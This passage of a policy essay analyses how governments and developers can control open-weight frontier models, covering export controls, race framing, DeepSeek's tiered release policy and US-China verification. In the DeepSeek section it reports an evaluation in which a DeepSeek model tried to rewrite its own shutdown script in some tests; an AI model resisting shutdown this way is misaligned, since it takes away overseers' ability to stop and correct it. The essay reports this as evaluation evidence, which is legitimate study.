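Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls model weights "the cleanest fit" for export control. But a closed model's weights stay on the developer's servers, so controlling them would mostly affect the company's foreign staff. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. American law is therefore clearest about sending unpublished weights abroad. It is unclear about prompting a model remotely, and it barely addresses weights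 that anyone can download.

#### What the government could not do to an open model

Despite these doubts, one letter to one company ended access on every continent within hours. The pressure also led to a repair, which every user received when the service returned. Washington could neither end access to Kimi K2.7 nor get a repair to every user, because no company controlled the copies people already had. Four members of Congress, two from each party, raised this problem in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked whether open-weight models that remained unrestricted also had the ability that worried Commerce.

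The government can sometimes control closed models without using the law. For example, it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. But using this power gives customers a reason to avoid models subject to it. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the Japanese company Sakana advertised its new model as free of export-control risk, and that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, recommended open weights to customers who wanted to control their own fate.

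### Where a state can still act

Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that the United States cannot use export controls to stop frontier AI from spreading. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that the controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". The two positions are closer than they look, because Khawam agrees that developers lose control once the weights are public. No American legal tool can recall the weights or track each copy. The US government has tools that affect who can train the next model and who can run the current one at scale, though several of them fall outside export control law.

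#### Before publication

A government has the most control over an open-weight model before release, while the developer holds the only copies. It can require tests, delay the release or forbid it, and blocking a release keeps the weights from users in every country. However, it can do this only to developers under its own authority. The United States can block a release by Amazon and China can block one by Moonshot, but neither can easily block releases by the other's companies.

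Washington's power over even its own developers is less certain than Beijing's. The Commerce Department could require a licence before a company sends unpublished weights abroad, but under the current rule the company might avoid the requirement by publishing them. The department could close this gap by treating the upload itself as an export, as it did for encryption. The administration's new framework for testing models before release does not resolve the uncertainty. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* in October that the government had still not published the framework, which left unclear which models it covered.

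#### Hosting sites

Hugging Face is an American company, so the US government could try to make it remove a model. That would stop casual downloads and deter companies worried about legal risk. But it wouldn't stop anyone who already had a copy or was willing to use a foreign hosting site such as Alibaba's ModelScope.

Export law is a poor basis for such an order, since the files are already public. The president's power over foreign technology entering the American market is a better one, and Commerce considered using it against Chinese models in 2025. This power concerns imports, so the Harvard essay calls it a bad fit for Fable, but a Chinese model is an import. However, the statute behind it bars the president from restricting "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that limit when they blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020, and a company could argue that model weights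 are informational materials too.

#### Cloud providers

Control over cloud companies matters most for models like K3 that few people can run themselves. An American rule for hosts would reach nearly all of their customers, including those abroad. Hosts see the requests they process, so instead of a ban, the government could require them to screen for attacks and close the accounts of people who attempt them. The rule would not cover private servers, foreign clouds or models small enough to run on a desktop computer. If smaller models keep gaining the abilities of larger ones, more users would fall outside the rule every year.

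Cloud companies also rent out the computing that developers need for training. The House Select Committee on China says Chinese laboratories depend on foreign cloud computing because China cannot make enough good chips. In November, Washington introduced licences for large overseas installations to target this dependence.

#### Chips

Chip controls affect large Chinese laboratories and models that developers have not trained yet, but they do not affect models that are already public or people who need only a few chips to run one.

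How well export controls work is in dispute. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limited Chinese computing, but notes that DeepSeek still produced competitive models by using it more efficiently. The gap might have closed faster without the controls, so neither observation shows that they had no effect. Moonshot expects longer waits between models if it loses its overseas computing, which suggests that chips still matter.

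The policy has also been inconsistent. In January 2026 Washington reopened a way for Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China while Congress was considering tighter limits on remote access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called these mixed signals. The United States also does not hold this power entirely alone. The House committee credits the chokepoints to "the United States and its allies", since the most advanced chips come from Taiwan and the machines that make them come from the Netherlands.

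#### Business users and government buyers

A country can ban its companies from using certain models or threaten them with liability. These measures affect businesses that obey the law, but not criminals or anyone abroad. Nearly 200 American start-ups opposed broad restrictions because losing cheap models would raise their costs and strengthen the large closed providers, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*.

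Procurement is legally the easiest tool, because a government may choose what it buys. Procurement rules affect only public agencies, their contractors and, through them, some of the software industry. The federal ban on DeepSeek may affect the industry in this way.

### China's draft controls

The most important of these points of control for open models is the one before publication, and China currently has the most to control there. On 16 October 2026 its government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne, the commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

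The Chinese draft treats the deployment of a restricted model overseas as an export, but leaves foreigners free to use one through a website, an app or an API. The US Commerce Department tried to cut off that kind of use in its June order. The draft is closer to the abandoned Diffusion rule, which also restricted the transfer of model files but not remote access.

The draft exempts technology that is already public, including the weights of K3. If its simplified licensing for open-source exports applies to new releases, a Chinese developer would need permission before first uploading a model, and officials could grant it routinely or refuse it for the most dangerous models. The Diffusion rule required no such permission, because it exempted weights as soon as they were published.

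The list was still a draft in early December. Until a final version takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's October article *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*. The new system did not stop the release of K3.1 Pro in November. How strict it becomes will depend on the final list and on how officials use the simplified licences.

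A strict Chinese system would cover the developers of most of the leading open models, which no American measure can do directly. It would not cover Amazon, Mistral or any other foreign developer, and any of them could publish a model that Beijing would have withheld.

### What restraint is worth

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a developer has a powerful new model and can either publish the weights or offer it only through a monitored service. The numbers here are invented. With the monitored service, people cause 2 serious incidents a year using AI of this strength. With public weights they cause 5. Holding back therefore prevents 3 incidents a year, but only until someone else publishes an equally capable model:

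incidents prevented = (5 − 2) × months until an equal open model appears ÷ 12

| An equal open model appears after | Incidents prevented |
|---|---|
| 0 months | 0 |
| 4 months | 1 |
| 12 months | 3 |
| 24 months | 6 |

The developer shows the same restraint in every row, and only what others do changes. Restraint prevents one incident if a rival publishes after 4 months, and six if nobody does for 24 months. A government that could persuade the rival to wait too would prevent the other five, which it cannot do by tightening its own rules. If it thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, it should expect to prevent 3.5 incidents by acting alone.

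By the same reasoning, restraint by one country is most useful when its developers are well ahead of everyone else who publishes open models. In early December, Amazon's Ergo trailed Moonshot's K3.1 Pro by about twelve weeks. If an equal open model would have taken about that long to appear, Moonshot could have prevented about 0.7 of an incident, at these invented rates, by keeping K3.1 Pro closed. Amazon could have prevented almost nothing by withholding Ergo, because a stronger open model was already available.

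The example leaves out the benefits of release. A longer delay prevents more incidents but keeps the model from people who would use it well, and that loss may be larger than the harm prevented. The figure of 5 incidents should already allow for attacks that defenders stop with the open model, and estimating it honestly would be hard.

The table also assumes that nothing else changes during the delay. If software companies use the four months to repair the flaws that the model can find, the rival's release may cause fewer than 5 incidents a year, and waiting would be worth more than the table suggests. It would be worth less if thieves stole the closed weights in the second month. The rival may also publish sooner to attract users disappointed by the first developer's delay, or it may find it easier to hold back too.

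Finally, the calculation counts every incident equally. If a model might help someone start a pandemic, a government would care more about the chance of a single incident than about the average number. Even a four-month delay could help a lot if the government used the time to prepare.

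## Whether talk of a race changes laws and company decisions

How long a developer should hold back a dangerous model depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. Race framing, which describes AI development as a contest that one country will win, may change those expectations. If American officials think China will publish whatever it can, and that the first country to publish gains a lasting advantage, they may see little point in waiting for safety tests. Critics think the framing has already weakened safety rules and made cooperation harder. Others reply that it only describes a real rivalry between the United States and China.

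### The argument against race framing

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished talk of an AI race from an actual race and examined the dangers of each. They feared that developers would cut corners on safety and that conflict would become more likely. They also looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage countries to cooperate.

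Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works at Cambridge, returned to the subject in 2025 in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. The fiction is the belief that the United States and China are racing towards AI so powerful that whoever builds it first will have a decisive and lasting advantage. In Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors writes that China's main AI plan never mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work). The plan is about using AI throughout the economy. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba do talk about reaching AGI, but they have far less money to spend on it than American companies.

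Two American law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), go further in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, arguing that AI has no finish line and that a leader often helps its pursuers. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it kept its methods secret, but competitors learned that the approach worked. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson also describe how belief in a race gives companies a patriotic excuse to neglect safety and can create a real race, because each country sees the other's investment as a threat and invests more.

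Talk of a race can support either keeping model weights secret or publishing them. An open release gives competitors the model itself, so a government that believes leading in AI brings a decisive advantage should want to keep its best weights secret. But David Sacks, the White House adviser, has defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", and on that view America should publish good models and get everyone to use them.

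The argument that the rivalry is real has considerable support. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, thinks Washington's account of the race is incomplete but accepts that the competition and its risks are real. Xue Lan, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, told a panel at the US Capitol in April 2026 that the race was "an inaccurate narrative", according to the Bitcoin Policy Institute, an American advocacy group critical of the event. But China would benefit if Washington relaxed. Wong (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, points out that a country can strengthen its technological lead by setting AI standards, so Chinese diplomacy on AI safety may be part of the competition.

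Two countries can compete hard even when there is no prize for finishing first, but what they do can depend heavily on whether they believe there is one.

### A game between two governments

Suppose two governments, A and B, each have a developer with a powerful new open model. Each government can require tests before release or let the developer release the model immediately, and must choose without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are invented. The first number in each cell is A's and the second is B's.

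| | B tests first | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| A tests first | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A releases at once | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both governments do best if both test. A government that tests alone gets only 1, because it loses users to its rival and is still exposed to the rival's untested model.

Let p be the probability that B tests. A can then work out what to expect from each choice:

testing: 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

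releasing at once: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Testing is better for A when 1 + 3p is greater than 2 + p, which means when A thinks B is more likely than not to test (p above one half). Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Two governments with moderate trust in each other can both test. Without that trust, both will release, even though both would have preferred that they both test.

If being the only one to release also earns a prize of 2, the lone releaser gets 5 instead of 3. Releasing at once is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is 1 more than testing for any value of p. A will release even if it is certain that B will test. B reasons in the same way, so each ends up with 2 when it could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance can't solve it if the game is played only once.

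Even a small prize makes testing harder to sustain. With a prize of half a point, A will test only if it thinks the chance that B will test is above two thirds. When the prize is more than one point, A won't test even if it is certain that B will.

Race talk could do harm by convincing each government that the other will never wait, which would lower p, or by convincing them that there is a prize. Governments act on the payoffs they believe in, so an imaginary prize affects their choices as much as a real one. If the prize is real, gentler words will not remove it. The governments would have to change the payoffs, for example by agreeing on a penalty of 2 for releasing alone, which would cancel the prize and restore the first game.

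The benefit of being first to publish an open model has probably been small so far. A country that publishes first may gain users for some months, but Mistral and Meta's Llama both lost most of their users once better free models appeared.

The game leaves out a lot, including the countries that have no say in the decision. Companies usually decide when to release, and governments control them only partly. More than two countries can publish strong models. A developer can also offer its model as a closed service while testing continues, and a release may help defenders, which would raise the payoff from publishing early. Perhaps the most important omission is that the same governments face this choice every few months. Each can therefore reward or punish what the other did last time, which may make cooperation possible even with the prize.

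### What lawmakers did when they heard the argument

American companies have used China as an argument against regulation since the mid-2010s, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technology such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. OpenAI's submission to the government on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, according to the publication Transformer. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder has close links to Anthropic, but it also includes Anthropic's chief executive among the people promoting the race.

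It is harder to show that talk of a race changes anyone's mind. The investor Marc Andreessen has described policymakers who favoured regulation until he brought up China, according to Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy magazine. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America says it is an open secret in Washington that one can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Both accounts come from people who lobby or watch lobbying, and neither shows how the lawmakers would otherwise have voted. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) relays a WIRED report that a group with backing from tech figures paid influencers to present China as a technological threat, so the group evidently expected the message to work.

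The record of actual decisions is mixed. Trump promised during the campaign to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day in office, and he revoked it on 20 January 2025, the same day that DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks then said R1 proved that Trump had been right, but the promise came before the release, so R1 can only have been a justification after the fact. A more general fear of China may still have been among the original reasons.

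In 2024, a California bill called SB 1047 would have required safety testing of powerful AI models before release. Opponents warned on a campaign website, which had funding from Andreessen's firm, that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, mainly objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering how people would use them. Talk about China continued, but a year later he signed a different law, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

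The race argument failed more clearly in Congress in 2025. Supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws warned in advertisements that "we can't let China get the upper hand", but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the moratorium. In December, Trump pursued part of the same aim by executive order, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and again citing a race with America's adversaries.

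Talk of a race has also led to restrictions. The Biden administration's chip export controls came from officials who wanted to keep China from reaching AGI first. The government also probably cares about more than speed, since it issued the June 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Talk of a race seems most useful to officials who already want a particular policy and need a reason that both parties will accept.

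#### Experiments on framing

Researchers can separate the effect of race talk from the effect of the rivalry itself by giving different texts to otherwise similar people. *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* reports such an experiment, which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran in a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. Some participants read a text stressing American leadership, while others read about the risks of an arms race or about humanity's common interests. They then rated two policies: investing more in military AI to keep up with China, and working with China to avoid an arms race. People who had read about the risks of an arms race agreed more with cooperation than with military investment.

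This is some evidence that framing affects opinion. But the participants were members of the public who answered a question about military spending right after reading a paragraph, and the experiment did not isolate any effect on rules for publishing weights.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found strong support for regulating AI in all seven, with the highest support in China, the United Kingdom and the United States. The study's experiment compared different designs of regulation, so it shows more about which rules people want than about what changes their minds. Still, if years of race talk had turned the public against regulation, support would probably be lower in China and the United States, the two countries said to be racing. Such talk may have more effect in meetings between lobbyists and lawmakers, which public surveys don't measure.

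### From Kimi K3 to the August review

The dispute over Kimi K3 in summer 2026 is a better test than most because it directly concerned open weights and ended in a policy.

After Moonshot announced the model on 16 July, administration officials accused the company of distilling Claude and considered sanctions. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open models. OpenAI also said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and asked for a national framework for evaluating new models quickly, but it didn't explain how the framework would work. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, although there were no detailed standards for American models yet.

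The industry's letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, is dated 24 July. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) credits Microsoft with organising it, while Axios calls it Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's letter. The letter's title presents open models as a national asset.

Google and OpenAI did not sign the letter at first but did so over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. That left Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that had declined. On Monday 27 July, the day Moonshot uploaded K3's weights, Amodei published a reply. He set out his proposals for mandatory testing and tighter chip controls, and rejected the letter's claim that open weights necessarily make AI safer.

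The next day, employees of the leading laboratories published their own letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,324 signatures by early August. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. Amodei signed it, and so did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, although OpenAI itself signed a letter about American leadership in the same few days.

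#### Who stood to gain

Each side accused the other of acting out of self-interest. David Sacks said that Anthropic was using safety to protect its business. Amodei admitted that a ban on Chinese open models would shield American laboratories from competition, but said this "has never been my goal". Many of the letter's signatories profit when models are cheap.

Commercial interest explains Nvidia's position well, but not the split among the closed laboratories so well. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* notes that Google and OpenAI depend on the same business model as Anthropic, yet they signed and Anthropic refused. Signing was easy, since the letter did not oblige anyone to publish a model, and it put the two companies on good terms with Nvidia and with developers. Anthropic lost some goodwill by refusing while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. This is slight evidence that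 Amodei is sincere, although a company that markets itself as careful may also gain from refusing publicly.

Both camps argued in terms of a race. The letter said openness would keep America ahead, and Amodei said chip controls would. So the race framing alone cannot explain which side prevailed.

#### The voluntary review

After an executive order in June, the administration's voluntary review of powerful models took shape in August. It apparently excludes open-weight models, whether American or Chinese. MacCarthy attributes this partly to a successful campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. He says the campaign aimed to stop export controls and other restrictions on Chinese models, and also won open-weight models an exemption from safety review. He considers the review "voluntary in name only" for closed developers, because the government can threaten them with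 export controls.

The government reviews the best American closed models before release, but K3 and its successors can enter the American market without review. This is a strange result if the aim was to beat China. The industry's interest in cheap models that anyone can adapt explains it better than fear of China does. Officials may also have wanted to spare American open developers such as Meta from review, and a rule that exempted only American models would have been hard to defend on safety grounds.

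The argument continued after the decision, when Amodei wrote on X in mid-August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and exempt smaller ones. David Sacks answered that a regulator, which he called "a DMV for AI" after the American offices that license drivers, would create long queues and "handicap the U.S. relative to China". Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that China already has some stricter rules than the United States, for instance on labelling AI-generated content. China had adopted no comparable law on testing for dangerous capabilities, so the prediction that it will not accept the same constraints is more plausible there.

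### Why companies open and close their models

OpenAI offers the clearest example of Chinese competition changing a release decision. Before 2025, it had last published a language model's weights in 2019, with GPT-2. Days after DeepSeek released R1, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Reddit that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025. Altman told CNBC that if it hadn't, the world would have been built mostly on Chinese open models, and that this was an important factor in the decision, though not the only one.

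OpenAI may have released gpt-oss to win back some of the developers who build on Qwen or DeepSeek. It could do this without giving away much, because gpt-oss was weaker than the closed models it was selling. Altman's explanation fits this commercial motive as well as it fits a contest between nations. Neither motive stopped OpenAI from delaying the release to run its worst-case tests.

Business interests seem to influence Meta's release decisions more than rivalry with China does. In a 2024 essay defending open release, Zuckerberg argued that closing American models would not keep them from China. He also gave a commercial reason, that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model." By July 2026 Meta was offering a closed model, Muse Spark 1.1, through an API, and in August it was planning to publish the weights of version 1.2. Rivalry with China was intense throughout, so it cannot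 by itself explain why Meta moved from open to closed and then partly back. The money Meta hoped to earn from each model is a more likely reason, though safety concerns may have contributed.

Companies have also slowed down despite strong competition. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its safeguards, and OpenAI also paused some training in 2026, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. Both companies are ahead of the open developers, so a two-month delay hurts them less than it would hurt a company trying to catch up. In China, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, and Alibaba and Tencent have announced measures to reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

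### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. The company said it would keep publishing weights, but for the first time it set out when it would not. The document had disappeared from its website by the next day, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek still stands by every detail.

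The policy covers four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control. DeepSeek assesses each separately, so a model with mediocre general ability can still face strict limits if it is very good at hacking. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*, reports that testers must establish what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

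A model that DeepSeek has approved for its own online service needs a separate approval before the company can publish the weights. For this second approval, DeepSeek repeats the tests without the service's filters, because people who download the model do not get them. In a recent evaluation, Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the filters and 12 per cent with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Testing without filters is still milder than OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, which involved fine-tuning the model as a malicious user could.

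DeepSeek then assigns the model one of three tiers for each danger by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models.

| Tier | The model's level for a given danger | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Routine evaluation |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against red lines, risk-reduction measures, tests without filters, and approval by the company's ethics committee; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
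| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Analysis showing a documented safety margin below the red lines, and approval by the ethics committee |

The red lines are levels of danger that a model should not reach. DeepSeek's analysis follows a framework from Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's teams, including management, safety, legal and product, and can invite outside experts.

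#### How the permitted level rises

DeepSeek compares its models with those of other companies, so its limits change whenever those companies release new models. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on hacking ability and the best closed model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 60 is in L2, so it needs a red-line analysis and the committee's approval. If a rival then publishes an open model that scores 65, DeepSeek's unchanged model drops to L1 and needs only routine evaluation.

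The upper boundary also moves, and a closed release alone can move it. A DeepSeek model that scores 85 starts in L3. If an American laboratory then releases a closed model that scores 90, DeepSeek's model falls to L2, and the company no longer has to document a safety margin to the same standard, even if no one has published an open model nearly as strong.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, matched Mythos 5 on some hacking tests, but newer closed models are stronger. If DeepSeek had built K3.1 Pro, the model would probably have been in L2 for hacking. Now that Moonshot has published it, a DeepSeek model slightly worse at hacking would be in L1.

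This design focuses on marginal risk, so it can miss a large total risk that builds up from many small additions. DeepSeek partly allows for this by recording both the marginal and the cumulative contribution of a release to each risk, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026). The red lines should also not move when a rival publishes. But a model in L1 does not need the red-line analysis, so once any company has published a model beyond a red line, slightly weaker ones could follow with much less scrutiny.

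The policy has no fixed numerical limits and does not commit DeepSeek to publishing its full safety analysis for the strongest models. Outsiders would therefore find it hard to tell whether a model was in a lower tier because it was safe or because competitors had moved the boundary.

National rivalry is not an obvious motive for the policy. The four dangers it lists are nearly the same as those in the EU's code of practice, so European law may have influenced it, even though DeepSeek has not signed the code. Beijing's draft export controls may also have influenced it, since a company with its own release rules may find it easier to get a licence. A written policy may also reassure business customers who want to run the weights themselves.

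### Rules that depend on competitors

Several American companies have written something similar into their safety policies. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the danger had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It also had to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

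Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar exception. If another company passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because it would then add little to the risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind wrote more generally in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

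Meta's framework from the same month is closer to DeepSeek's. Meta's highest risk category covered models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, which excluded any model, however dangerous, that only duplicated what people could already get elsewhere.

None of these clauses requires the competitor to be foreign. OpenAI's would apply equally to a reckless company in San Francisco or Beijing, so competition between companies would be enough to trigger them even if nobody spoke of a national race. A government that wanted to prevent this would have to deal with competition among its own companies as well as competition from China.

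OpenAI's version has one clear advantage over DeepSeek's: OpenAI has to decide to lower its standard and say so, which gives governments and the public a chance to object. Under DeepSeek's policy, the standard falls automatically when someone else publishes a stronger model. If several developers used rules like DeepSeek's, each stronger release would loosen the limits on the others. A fixed reference point would avoid this problem, but if DeepSeek adopted one alone, it would eventually have to withhold models that its competitors were free to publish.

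## Whether rival governments could agree on release rules and check them

If the strongest developers all faced the same limit on releases, none of them would fall behind by obeying it, but such a limit would require an agreement between the United States and China. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. They have agreed to keep talking and to warn each other of incidents, but have adopted no rule on publishing weights.

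### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

After the first meeting, in Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China would draw up a protocol to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) quote this remark and trace the talks to Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos. Taken literally, Bessent's aim would rule out publishing the weights of any powerful model, since criminals could download them too. But he was probably thinking of closed models like Mythos, and may have meant only that companies should guard them better.

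China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that Trump and Xi had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The US government had issued no similar statement when the think tank CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* the week after the summit.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session of the US-China dialogue on AI took place in September, during trade talks in the United States. Before Xi's state visit to Washington that month, Trump played down expectations. He said AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)).

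The two governments then announced the same two measures, a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces their wording, which differs slightly. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council called them the AI Dialogue. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November, and the State Council put it "in" November. The White House also said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), but the Chinese text does not use it.

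The term for these models matters little while the two sides are only talking, but a rule has to define which models it covers. Most researchers use "superintelligence" (SI) to mean AI far more capable than people. Under that definition, a limit on publishing SI could apply to no existing model, while under a looser definition it could apply to Kimi K3. The consultant Paul Triolo expected the talks to begin with basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

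Bessent came closest to discussing release rules on 10 November, when he said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Such an exchange would not commit either country to running the tests. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

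Trump and Xi met for the third time on 19 November in Shenzhen, and the accounts of that meeting differ more. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Bessent reported a more specific commitment, absent from the Chinese account, that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved.

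In the same interview, Bessent said that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Open weights do not appear in either government's September wording on AI or in Xinhua's account of Shenzhen. The incident channel could still be useful. If Moonshot discovered a dangerous ability in a model it had already published, Beijing could warn Washington, and American companies could start repairing the software at risk. But the channel works only if the other government answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

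### Forums with more countries

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. It asked the panel for reports that inform policy without prescribing it, and limited both bodies to non-military uses of AI. The panel could assess how much danger an open release adds, but neither body can require a developer to delay one. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members. China's foreign ministry said in September that the UN should have the central role in governing AI, and that China would keep talking to Washington (Xinhua).

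Trump has since rejected global rules in general. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen, on the day he met Xi, Trump said the United States opposed regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The international network of government AI institutes has the most relevant expertise because its members test models. Its first joint exercise, in November 2024, tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B and showed that small differences in method could change the results. China is not a member, so the network has no official link to the government with authority over most of the leading open developers.

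Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced the plan on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. "Independent checks" could include testing a model before its developer publishes the weights. The G20 is a sensible place to propose this because its members include the United States, China and France, where nearly all the leading open developers are based. However, the G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding.

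### What another government could check

Suppose the United States and China agreed that developers must test a model for listed capabilities, such as breaking into a simulated company network, before publishing its weights. If the result were above a limit, the developer would have to withhold the weights. Each government would want to know whether the other's developers were obeying the rule.

#### The published model

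The published model is the easiest thing to check, because American testers can download a Chinese model and repeat the tests without permission from Moonshot or the Chinese government.

Rival governments can also check whether a developer released the same model it tested. Before the tests, the developer computes a hash of the weight files, a short string of characters derived from their contents, and sends it to the other government. Changing even one weight would almost certainly change the hash, and nobody can work out the weights from it. After the release, the other government hashes the public files, and if the two hashes match, the files are the same. The developer would have to test the final version, since compressing the model afterwards would also change the hash.

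Repeating the tests is less conclusive, because a model's results vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a developer reports that its model completed the simulated attack in 1 of 10 attempts, and a foreign laboratory then gets 3 out of 10. The difference is only weak evidence that the developer misreported its result. If the model's true success rate were the same in both laboratories, the foreign one would still get at least three of the four total successes about 29 per cent of the time.

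If two laboratories each made 100 attempts, a gap as large as 10 successes against 30 would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. That many runs would be affordable, at 8,500 dollars per laboratory, based on the 85 dollars per run that AISI, the British testing institute, reported for one such test with Claude Opus 4.6. The laboratories would still have to give the model the same tools and time, or the gap might only reflect how they ran the test.

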